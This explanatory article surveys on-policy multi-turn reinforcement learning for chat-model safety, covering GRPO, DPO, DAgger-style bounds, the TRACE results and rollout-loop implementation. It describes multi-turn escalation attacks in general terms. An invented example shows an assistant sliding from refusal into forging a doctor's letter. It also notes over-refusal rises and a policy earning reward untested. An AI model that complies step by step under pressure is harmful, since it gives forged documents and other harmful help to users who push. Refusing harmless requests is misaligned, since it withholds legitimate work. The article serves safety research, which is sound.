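# On-policy multi-turn reinforcement learning with simulated users for language-model safety

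## Background: conversations, training and where the history comes from

On-policy multi-turn reinforcement learning with simulated users is a method of training chat models. The model in training holds whole conversations with a second language model that plays the user, a judge scores the results, and training makes the responses that scored well more likely. Developers who use the method for safety want an assistant that keeps to a sound decision when the user insists, escalates or attacks, and that still helps with harmless requests. The usual alternative is to train on stored conversations, in which the earlier turns are fixed regardless of what the model would have said.

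In an invented example of the problem, a user asks an assistant for a doctor's letter certifying an illness the user never had. The assistant declines and offers to help draft an honest message to the employer. The user says their job depends on the letter. The assistant sympathizes, declines again, and adds a list of what such letters usually contain. The user asks for the list in full sentences, and the assistant writes the letter.

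Each message in this exchange is a turn. The length of a conversation, H, counts only the assistant's turns, so here H is 3. The history is everything said before the current response. When the assistant wrote the letter, the history included its two refusals and its list. The policy is the model itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a history. A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's messages. A judge is a model or classifier that scores responses or conversations for safety and helpfulness. If it saw only the last exchange here, it would see a request to turn a list into sentences, which looks harmless on its own. The reward is the number the model is trained to increase, often the judge's score.

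### Why longer conversations are harder to keep safe

Long conversations are harder to keep safe partly because each turn is another chance to fail. If an assistant fails with probability p at every turn, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in H turns is 1 − (1 − p)^H. With a 3% chance per turn, the chance over ten turns is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. To keep the ten-turn chance at 3%, a developer would have to cut the per-turn chance to roughly 0.3%.

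Turns in a real conversation depend on each other because each answer becomes part of what the next one responds to. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how risk grows over a conversation in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model played a companion character, such as a friend or partner, while a simulated user probed for one specific harmful behavior. The average share of unsafe conversations was 9.80% with one turn, 19.71% with three, 25.08% with five and 28.14% with seven. Only 16.42% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations became unsafe at the first reply. Rates varied widely between models, rising from 1.24% to 5.39% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 23.02% to 57.91% for Qwen3-32B. The simulated user had instructions to apply pressure, so none of these figures is a failure rate among ordinary users.

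If each turn had an independent 9.80% chance of failure, the cumulative failure rate would have reached about 51% by seven turns, far above the 28% that Liao and colleagues found. Some of the gap probably comes from averaging over settings and models that vary in difficulty, because the conversations still safe after five turns are disproportionately the easy ones.

Dependence between turns can also raise the share of conversations that contain an unsafe reply. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 three-turn medical conversations in which a seriously ill user announces a plan to self-treat and asks about medication. The first reply was unsafe in 26.4% of conversations. If each reply were independently unsafe at that rate, about 60% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply, but 71.6% did. Among conversations that began with a strictly safe reply, 61.4% later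 contained an unsafe one. The rate of unsafe replies peaked at 63.0% on the second turn and fell to 53.1% on the third.

In these comparisons, the later messages may simply have asked for worse things. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, held the harmful goal constant. Presenting it over several turns instead of in one message raised the harm score of GPT-5-mini from 0.00% to 14.39%, and that of the small open model Qwen3-4B from 0.76% to 42.42%. Such goals get through partly because the meaning of a request depends on its history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes this point about users in distress, whose later questions can look ordinary to a reader who has not seen the earlier ones.

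The newest models do much better on some subjects than on others. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on election misuse. The model handled every harmful single request safely and, when reached directly without added instructions, behaved appropriately throughout 99% of multi-turn conversations. On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported safe answers to 99.30% of risky single requests but appropriate behavior throughout only 60% (±14 points) of multi-turn conversations. With the standing instructions of the claude.ai product, the multi-turn figure was 94%. The single-turn and multi-turn test sets differ in content, so the gap between their results may not be due to conversation length alone.

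### Training on a single response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on judgments about its answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on good example answers. Second, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, people mark which they prefer, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. Third, the fine-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the fine-tuned model toward higher scores.

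For the letter in the example, one sampled answer might decline and offer help with an honest message, while the other supplies the forgery. If people prefer the refusal, the reward model learns to score it higher. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

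Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. The last phase then looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, normally the model after the first phase, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy could start producing odd text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Feedback can also come from an AI. People write a rubric, such as a description of what counts as harmless, and a language model, instead of human labelers, uses it to compare pairs of answers.

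Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a way of carrying out the last phase. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper substitute for the older algorithm PPO, which needs a critic, a second large network that predicts how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of response i, meaning how much better it did than comparable responses, is

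$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the policy maximizes the average over the group of the following quantity, in the form that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives:

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio ρ_i is the probability of the response under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 when updating on a single batch.

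Suppose a judge gives 1 to a safe response and 0 to an unsafe one, and seven of eight responses are safe. The formula gives each safe response an advantage of about +0.38 and the unsafe one about −2.65, so the update weights the rare failure most heavily. If all eight are safe, or all eight unsafe, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives nearly unanimous groups more weight relative to evenly split ones, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified as a difficulty bias. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. It also changes how the objective accounts for length, because *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the original version penalized each token of a bad answer less as the answer got longer. Multi-turn versions of GRPO also need a way to assign credit to individual turns.

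Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalized objective above, whose best policy has a known mathematical form, and solved that form for the reward. The result expresses the reward through the policy itself, as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is an ordinary classification loss on pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other:

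$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability of the correct preference is one half. Each step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, giving the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. Multi-turn versions compare longer stretches of conversation in the same way.

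### A conversation as a decision process

Everything so far treats the prompt as something that simply arrives. In a conversation, the assistant's own answers help to produce the next prompt. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, write this down as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. Let x_t be the user's message at turn t and y_t the assistant's response. Then

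$$s_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, y_t)$$

The state s_t is the history, and the action is a whole response drawn from the policy. T represents the user by assigning a probability to each possible reply. Drawing one of these replies is the random transition to the next state. The process stops after H assistant turns.

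The single-response setting does not have that randomness. After the first refusal in the letter example, one user thanks the assistant and leaves while another presses on, so the same good answer can lead to different conversations. If r_t is the reward at turn t, the return from turn t is r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_H. The policy should maximize the expected return from the first turn, which is an average over possible conversations. Gao and colleagues use a single reward for the finished conversation, which is equivalent to setting every r_t except the last to zero. The assistant's second answer, with its list, then has a low return because the letter followed, even if a judge would have passed the list on its own.

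The transcript also leaves out the user's goals. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a hidden state that the assistant never observes directly. The assistant has to act on the history alone, even though a novelist and a forger can send the same first message.

### Where the training history comes from

Trainers can fill in the history s_t in several ways, and the choice determines what the policy can learn about its own influence.

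The easiest source of history is a fixed transcript. Trainers take a stored conversation, treat everything before the final reply as one long prompt, and train the model only on that reply. This works with any single-response method without modification; Rafailov and colleagues handled a public set of multi-turn conversations this way when they tested DPO. In the letter example, the model would receive the two refusals and the list in its prompt and ideally learn to decline the third request, but it would get no training on whether to write the list.

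A second option keeps the user's messages fixed and lets the current model write every assistant turn. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical test, each model received the same three messages but saw its own earlier answers between them. Gao and colleagues trained on such conversations in one experiment, taking the questions from existing dialogues. In their notation, T then depends only on the user's earlier messages, not on the responses. Fixed messages cause problems when the model behaves differently from the original assistant. If it refuses to list the contents of a doctor's letter, for example, the user's stored third message is still a request for the list in full sentences.

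In a full on-policy rollout, the policy and a simulated user answer each other from the opening message to the end. "On-policy" means that the model trains on text its current version has just produced, including the earlier assistant turns in the history. In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-it to simulate the user in conversations of up to five turns, but their goal was better answers in general, not safety. Guo and colleagues used rollouts with a simulated malicious user for safety, but they trained a separate monitor that advises the assistant and left the assistant itself unchanged.

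| Source of the conversation | Earlier assistant turns | User messages | What reacts to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transcript, last reply trained | Stored, by people or another model | Stored | Nothing |
| Fixed user messages, fresh replies | Written by the current policy | Stored | The assistant's half of the history |
| Full on-policy rollout | Written by the current policy | Written by a simulated user | The whole history after the opening message |

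Fixed-transcript training uses stored conversation histories, but it is easy to mistake for on-policy training because the current model often generates the final reply. For example, a trainer can use GRPO to sample eight new responses from the current model to the same stored history. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classifies such training as off-policy with respect to the states, because the histories reflect the habits of whoever wrote the logs and do not change as the policy changes. This creates a distribution shift between the histories the model sees in training and those it encounters in use.

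## Why training on fixed conversation histories can fall short

The mismatch between the histories a model sees in training and in use is older than chat models. A text generator usually learns to predict each word from the correct words before it, but in use it predicts each word from the ones it has already written. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to correct histories.

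Suppose a model should output a row of zeros. It has learned to copy the previous digit, but 2% of the time it writes a one for a zero or a zero for a one. If the model is given the correct previous digit at every step, it makes 0.2 errors in ten digits on average. If it copies from its own output instead, one slip makes the digits that follow ones until another slip turns them back to zeros. It then averages about 0.98 wrong digits in ten and about 38 in a hundred, compared with 2 in a hundred when it is given the correct digits.

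### Imitation learning and DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence problem of this kind as one case of a wider weakness in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert. The simplest method, behavior cloning, records the expert at work and then trains the learner to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation.

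Suppose the task has H steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. As long as the learner copies correctly, it stays in situations like the recorded ones. After its first mistake, it may meet situations that no recording covers, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step. A mistake is possible at each of H steps and can affect up to H steps, so the learner's loss can exceed the expert's by as much as H²ε. Ross and colleagues point to problems where the gap does grow this way. The gap is far smaller in tasks where the learner soon recovers from a mistake.

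Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), adds situations the learner reaches to the training data. It begins with ordinary behavior cloning. The learner then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. A new learner trains on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Early on, the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor learner reaches situations that a better one would never meet. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

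With DAgger, the bound on the extra cost becomes uHε plus a constant, where ε is how often the learner disagrees with the expert in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to H. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than before.

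If we count the unsafe replies in a conversation, safety looks like a favorable case for DAgger. An expert who takes over after the assistant has listed what a doctor's letter contains can still decline to write the letter, so u is about 1. But many safety tests count a conversation as failed once any reply is unsafe. The total for a conversation then cannot exceed 1, and behavior cloning also has a bound of Hε, because the learner must depart from a safe expert at least once to fail. Whether the worst case grows with the square of the conversation's length therefore depends partly on how we count failures.

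Like DAgger, on-policy reinforcement learning trains on conversations the model itself has taken part in, but it uses a judge's rewards instead of an expert's labels. It can also reward an early reply for what happens later in the conversation, which copying an expert's reply at each turn does not do. REFUEL, proposed by Gao and colleagues, also trains on the model's own conversations, so that the training histories resemble those the model will encounter in use.

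### Do language models behave this way?

Language models get worse after their own mistakes in at least some settings. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a feedback loop in long, repetitive tasks, in which errors in a model's context lead to more errors. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model weakened the loop. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect appears regardless of model size but disappears when the model reasons before answering. The older argument may therefore be weaker for current reasoning models. However, the tasks were dictionary lookups and running sums, which are very different from resisting a manipulative user.

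Coding agents provide a closer test, because they work over dozens of turns and read their own earlier actions. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that the histories of a student model and an expert model drifted further apart as a task went on. In its method, the student starts the task and the expert takes over at a random turn. The student then trains only on the expert's part, and only when the finished code passes its tests. Compared with training on complete expert runs, this gave relative gains of 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion.

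Training on the student's own complete runs worked badly, even when Lauffer and colleagues kept only the successful ones. Some of those runs contained long loops of nearly identical actions, which training reinforced. Histories from the student were useful, but copying the student's own actions worked poorly without a reward to distinguish good actions from bad.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) randomly chose whether a student or a teacher model acted at each turn, and reduced the teacher's share of turns over time. Their 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, and beat the strongest alternative by 3.6 percentage points. That alternative trained on histories the student had produced by itself, so the margin is evidence for having a teacher take some of the turns.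 Their method also beat training the student to copy the teacher's runs, and it beat GRPO, though GRPO received a smaller set of training tasks. Neither coding study measured safety.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute that fixed demonstrations must do worse. The H² result comes from an analysis that counts disagreements with the expert. Language models usually train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the expert's action, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. For a deterministic expert and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, they proved that with log loss the bound grows only linearly with length when task penalties add up over steps, and does not depend on length when the total penalty has a fixed limit. Without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training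 can improve on this.

The proof assumes that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, which may not be true when a small model copies a much larger one. If the expert acts partly at random, as a language model does when it samples replies, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, and suggest it may help when the learner cannot fully represent the expert. Their result also assumes good demonstrations of every turn, not just the last reply.

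### A bound for conversations

Wang and colleagues carried the argument over to conversations by asking how far apart the returns of two policies can be. Call the trained policy π and the policy that wrote the stored conversations π′, and number the assistant's turns from 0 to H − 1. The policy deviation at turn t is

$$\varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_t^{\pi'}} \big\|\pi(\cdot\mid h) - \pi'(\cdot\mid h)\big\|_1$$

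where d_t^{π′} is the distribution of histories that π′ produces by turn t. The double bars mean that one takes the difference in probability for every possible response, ignores the sign, and adds up the results. A deviation of 0.02 therefore means that one percentage point of probability has moved from some responses to others. Let Δ_t be the same kind of distance between the histories the two policies produce by turn t.

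Both policies face the same opening messages, so Δ_0 = 0. At turn t, the histories differ by Δ_t and the responses to a given history by ε_t on average, so the pairs of history and response differ by at most Δ_t + ε_t. The user then replies. If the same user talks to both policies, this step cannot increase the distance, because it treats identical pairs identically. Hence

$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta_t \le \varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

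If no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, the expected rewards at turn t differ by at most R_max(Δ_t + ε_t), which is at most R_max(ε_0 + … + ε_t). Now add up all the turns. The deviation at turn i counts once at turn i and once at every later turn, which makes H − i times:

$$\text{difference in expected return} \;\le\; R_{\max}\,\big[\,H\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\,\varepsilon_1 + \dots + 2\,\varepsilon_{H-2} + \varepsilon_{H-1}\,\big]$$

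With a deviation of 0.02 at every turn and R_max = 1, the bound for five turns is 0.02 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.3. For ten turns it is 0.02 × 55 = 1.1, so doubling the length almost quadruples the bound. Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the difference between simulated and real users.

The theorem does not establish their conclusion that errors from training on fixed histories compound quadratically. It sets an upper limit on the difference between two policies' returns, and either policy could have the higher return. The bound would hold even if training on stored conversations made a model much better than the one that wrote them. The derivation does not depend on how π was trained, so the same bound applies to a policy trained through live conversation.

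One could even use the theorem to defend fixed histories, because a policy that changes little will encounter nearly the same histories as before. A trainer can measure the change on the stored conversations and keep it small. If training changes the policy a lot, the stored histories go out of date.

The quadratic growth also depends on when the rewards arrive. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the final result. Then only the last turn contributes to the difference in returns, and the same proof gives R_max(ε_0 + … + ε_{H−1}). With the numbers above, that is 0.1 for five turns and 0.2 for ten.

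To show that training on fixed histories hurts performance, one needs evidence that the trained model does worse on histories it produces itself. In the example of the doctor's letter, the model might learn from stored conversations to decline a third request after two clean refusals. In use, however, it writes the list on the second turn and then responds to a history that contains the list. It may still decline the third request, or it may keep complying.

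### Fixed and interactive training compared

Wang and colleagues tested the two kinds of training on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, using GRPO for both. In the mathematics task, the model helped a simulated student solve a problem. In the editing task, it revised a document for a user who gave vague instructions. They scored the revision with BLEU, which measures how closely its wording matches a reference text. Each test used 200 held-out items and three runs.

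| Training | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Editing score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Interaction with an uncalibrated simulated user | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |

Interactive training scored 4.3 points higher than training on fixed histories in mathematics but 7.7 points lower in editing, where it left the model well below its starting point. Wang and colleagues also report the average of the two scores, which was 59.4 for fixed histories and 57.7 for interaction. The gain in mathematics amounts to about nine problems out of 200, and the interactive runs had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

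The two conditions also used different models to play the user. Qwen3-235B, a large model, wrote the user's messages in the stored conversations and played the user in the final test, while the interactive runs used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The model trained on fixed histories was therefore tested on user messages like those it had seen in training, which may explain part of the interactive runs' loss in editing. When Wang and colleagues first trained the small simulated user on the large one's messages, the editing score recovered to 34.6. In mathematics, interactive training scored higher despite this disadvantage.

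The stored histories were also unusually close to those the model would produce during training, because the original Gemma model had written the assistant's turns. The interactive runs lasted only 10 updates in mathematics and 20 in editing, so the policy had little time to move away from its starting point. Transcripts from people or from an unrelated assistant would have been a harder test of training on fixed histories. Neither task concerns safety or involves a user who wants something the assistant should refuse.

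### The case for single-turn training

It remains an open question how much safety training needs to include long conversations, if at all. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) examines whether safety learned from single-turn data fails as a conversation builds up. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* that single-turn data can help a great deal. Many different attacks lead to similar harmful answers, so if training makes such an answer unlikely wherever the model might begin to write it, it may not matter much which attack was used.

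Two models can behave identically on every training prompt, yet in an attack that the training data do not cover, one can give only safe replies and the other only unsafe ones. A low training loss on single prompts therefore guarantees nothing about multi-turn attacks without an assumption about how behavior generalizes. The same limit applies to training on any finite set of histories, including those from live rollouts.

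Li and colleagues add an assumption about individual tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. The unsafe mass at each point in a reply is the probability that the next token is unsafe. They pair risky points in a multi-turn attack with points in the training data that express the same harmful intent. A point in the attack counts as covered if training has reduced the unsafe mass at its partner by a factor of at least a. The two points must also be similar enough that their unsafe masses are within a factor of b of each other, both before and after training.

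For a covered point, the unsafe mass after training is at most b times the mass at its partner, which is at most 1/a of what it was before. The original mass at the partner was in turn at most b times the original mass at the point itself. Together these steps give a factor of b²/a. Let ρ be the share of the original model's unsafe mass that lies at covered points, and let L, the leakage, be any increase at the others. If every unsafe reply contains at least one unsafe token at a risky point, then

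$$\text{expected unsafe replies} \;\le\; \Big[1 - \rho\Big(1 - \frac{b^2}{a}\Big)\Big]B + L$$

B is the original model's total unsafe mass over all the risky points the trained model reaches in an attack. With a tenfold reduction during training (a = 10), a transfer factor of b = 2, 80% coverage and no leakage, the term in brackets is 0.52, so the bound is about half of B. With b = 4, the term rises to 1.48, and the bound no longer implies any reduction.

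The condition a > b² does not include the length of the conversation, which makes the theorem attractive as a case for single-turn data. Length can still matter, because a long conversation may move to points that have no partner in the training data, which lowers ρ and can raise L, or it may make the model more compliant at covered points, which raises b. The theorem sets out conditions under which single-turn training would be enough, but nobody has yet checked whether they hold, and Li and colleagues did not estimate coverage, transfer or leakage for any model. They point out that B uses the histories the trained model meets, so a bound below B does not prove that the trained model is safer than the original was on its own histories.

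### What TRACE achieved

The method trains on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe response and a harmful one. In the safe response, it gives more weight to tokens that lead toward a refusal. To find them, it compares the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and passes part of each token's credit back to the tokens before it. In "I cannot help", for example, the word "I" gets some of the credit for "cannot". In the harmful response, the method selects up to ten positions and lowers the probability of the token there and of likely alternatives. A penalty on the size of the gradient limits how far the model drifts.

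Li and colleagues tested five open models with seven multi-turn attacks. Two of the attacks replay fixed user messages, and in the other five a language model adapts its messages to the target's replies. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the seven attacks, where success rate is the share of attempts that draw at least one harmful reply. W-DOOR is an earlier safety method that also weights individual tokens.

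| Model | Original (%) | W-DOOR (%) | TRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 53.1 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 49.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 59.9 | 42.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 59.0 | 34.4 |
| Average | 57.1 | 52.8 | 29.0 |

Mean attack success was 28.98% with TRACE, compared with 52.81% with W-DOOR and about 57.1% for the original models. TRACE had the lowest rate for all 35 combinations of model and attack.

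Some of the published numbers look like copying errors. The original Qwen-3.5-27B has the same seven results as the original Llama-3.1-8B, to two decimal places, and W-DOOR has the same results on Qwen-3.6-27B as on Llama for six of the seven attacks. The conclusion does not depend on these rows, because on the three smaller models alone, the average falls from 59.5% for the originals to 27.0% with TRACE.

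Part of the improvement came with more over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.48% of the safe prompts in a standard test before training and 17.23% afterwards. A weaker penalty setting reduced this to 12.15%, with attack success at 31.32%. W-DOOR refused 11.75% of the same prompts but had an attack success rate of 59.28%, so more frequent refusal does not explain most of TRACE's lead over it. Li and colleagues chose their settings for Llama on the same benchmarks they report, which probably inflates that model's results somewhat. One attack, X-Teaming, still succeeded 54% of the time on average, and 77% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B.

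No baseline in the study trained on-policy over several turns. All seven used the same 400 single-turn examples, including X-Boundary, whose developers had designed it with multi-turn defense data. TRACE shows that single-turn data can produce a large gain against multi-turn attacks, but not how that gain compares with training on live conversations. But ordinary single-turn training can also make a model less safe, as five of the seven baselines made Llama-3.1-8B more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks on average.

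### What a decisive comparison would hold equal

A fair test would compare training on stored histories, training on full rollouts, and TRACE, starting each from the same model and using the same harmful goals and harmless requests. The same simulated user should write the user's messages in both the stored histories and the rollouts, so that the user does not differ between conditions as it did for Wang and colleagues. A fourth condition, which generates fresh conversations with the current model but trains only the last reply, would help explain any difference. If this did as well as full rollouts, the benefit would come from up-to-date histories, and rewarding early replies for their later effects would add little.

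Each method needs to be run with several random seeds, with the spread reported. The five runs behind each TRACE result share one training seed, and Li and colleagues report only averages. The methods also need equal compute. Rollouts use more compute per update, so training on stored histories would get more updates or more examples. Also reporting results at equal numbers of updates would show whether rollouts are better per update, per unit of compute, or neither.

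The test should use attackers that were not used in training, and they should adapt to each finished model with the same limit on turns and retries. The judge should be different from the one that supplied the rewards, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. In one example from Li and colleagues, the automated judge counted an attack as successful although the model had refused. Attack success should also be compared at equal rates of over-refusal, because a model can block every attack by refusing every request.

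Testing on too few goals also makes it hard to tell methods apart. Three of the seven attacks on TRACE used only about 150. If one method has an attack success rate of 30% and another 25%, testing each on 150 independent goals gives a margin of error of about ten points, twice the difference between them. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would take roughly 1,250 goals per method, or fewer if both methods face the same goals and their outcomes are compared goal by goal.

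## The rollout loop, step by step

On-policy training is a loop that produces a new batch of conversations in each iteration and discards it after the update. With GRPO as the training method, the loop looks like this:

```
repeat for each iteration:
    draw a batch of seeds, some harmful and some harmless
    for each seed:
        opening = simulated_user(seed)
        for k = 1 to K:
            history = [opening]
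            loop:
                reply = sample(policy, history)
                add reply to history; store its tokens and their probabilities
                if stopping_rule(history): leave the loop
                message = simulated_user(seed, history)
                add message to history
            R[k] = judge(seed, history)
        A[k] = R[k] - mean(R[1], ..., R[K])   for every k
    update the policy on the assistant's tokens, weighting conversation k by A[k]
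    discard the conversations
```

K is the number of conversations per seed, R is the reward, and A is the advantage. Open-source libraries such as verl and NeMo RL run most of this loop, and the developer supplies the simulated user and the judge. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* documents that library, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.experience.rollouts* (2025) contains NeMo RL's loop.

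### Seeds and opening messages

A seed is the material the simulated user starts from, such as a goal, some background and perhaps an image. In the doctor's letter example, a harmful seed might be the goal of getting a false medical certificate, and a harmless one might be a request for help telling an employer about a real illness. If the judge also rewards help, a model that refuses everything loses reward on the harmless seeds.

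All K conversations in a group start from the same opening message. If the openings differed, one conversation might score above average because its user asked for something milder, and GRPO would credit the policy for the difference. A shared opening does not fully remove this problem, because the simulated user's later messages still vary.

Most simulated users are chat models trained to write the assistant's half of a conversation. To make one write the user's half, the program has to swap the roles, so that the policy's replies appear as user messages and the simulated user's own earlier messages appear as assistant messages. If the swap is wrong, or the model returns to the assistant role, the simulated user starts answering questions and offering help. It may also refuse to write an attack. The judge then scores a polite conversation with nothing unsafe in it, and the policy gets a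 high reward without having been tested.

Formatting can cause role confusion on the policy's side too. Chat models use special markers around each message to identify who wrote it. NVIDIA's code converts the simulated user's message to tokens as raw text without adding these markers, a step left for later according to a comment in the code. The developer therefore has to include them in the text, or the policy may treat the user's message as a continuation of its own reply. The policy can also run past the end of its turn and write the user's next message. To prevent this, the code accepts stop strings, which end generation when the policy produces them.

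### Sampling the reply

GRPO can only compare replies that differ. NVIDIA's code has an option for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The option can be useful in testing, but in training it would make the first replies in a group nearly identical.

The program should also keep the exact tokens the policy produced. A model can write the same word as one token or as several. If the program saves only the text and converts it back into tokens for the update, it may get a different split, one the policy would rarely choose. The update then changes the probability of the wrong tokens. According to nano-verl's *Agent Loop* documentation, which comes from the verl project, developers found that converting the finished chat this way prevented PPO training from converging even in single-turn conversations.

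The chat formats of some reasoning models, such as Qwen3, remove the model's reasoning from everything before the last user message. By default, verl keeps all of the reasoning during both rollouts and updates. This makes the two consistent, but it fills up the context window and differs from ordinary use, which could matter for safety. A policy may keep refusing on the fifth turn because the history still contains its reasoning from the second turn that the request was harmful. In ordinary use, that reasoning would be gone. Developers can switch to the production format instead.

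### The user's reaction and the stopping rule

After each reply, the simulated user receives the conversation history and writes the next message. verl's *Interaction System for Multi-turn RL Training* defines this step as a function that returns whether to stop, the next message, a score and any other data. A similar component in NeMo RL, called an environment, returns the next message, a reward and whether the conversation has ended. Both libraries put the simulated user and the scoring behind one interface, although a developer can call separate models inside it.

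A simulated user who has succeeded or given up should end the conversation. Without a stopping rule, two chat models can keep thanking each other indefinitely. The default limit in NVIDIA's code is 999,999 turns, so in practice a conversation ends when the environment signals the end or the text reaches its maximum length. Swift, another open library, by default ends a conversation when a reply hits its length limit or the number of turns reaches a maximum set by the developer, according to its *Multi-turn Training* documentation.

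How a conversation ended affects how we should interpret its score. A conversation that stops after three turns may look safe only because the user had not yet made the harmful request. In one version of NVIDIA's loop, the natural termination rate also includes conversations that run out of space, so a developer needs to check the separate truncation rate as well. Another version, which runs each conversation independently, prints a message and ends the conversation if generation fails. The conversation keeps the reward it has collected so far.

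Both versions add up the rewards from all turns. If every safe reply earns 1, a safe ten-turn conversation earns 10 and a safe three-turn conversation earns 3. GRPO would then reinforce whatever kept the user talking. A single reward for the finished conversation, or an average over its turns, avoids this.

### Groups with identical scores

The share of groups whose scores are all identical, and which therefore give GRPO no training signal, depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose the judge gives only a pass or a fail, and each of K independent conversations fails with probability p. The chance that all the scores are identical is

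$$p^K + (1-p)^K$$

For K = 5, this is about 6% when the policy fails half the time, 59% when it fails 10% of the time and 90% when it fails 2% of the time. As the policy gets safer, more of the computation goes into conversations that do not change it. Seeds on which the policy always fails do not change it either.

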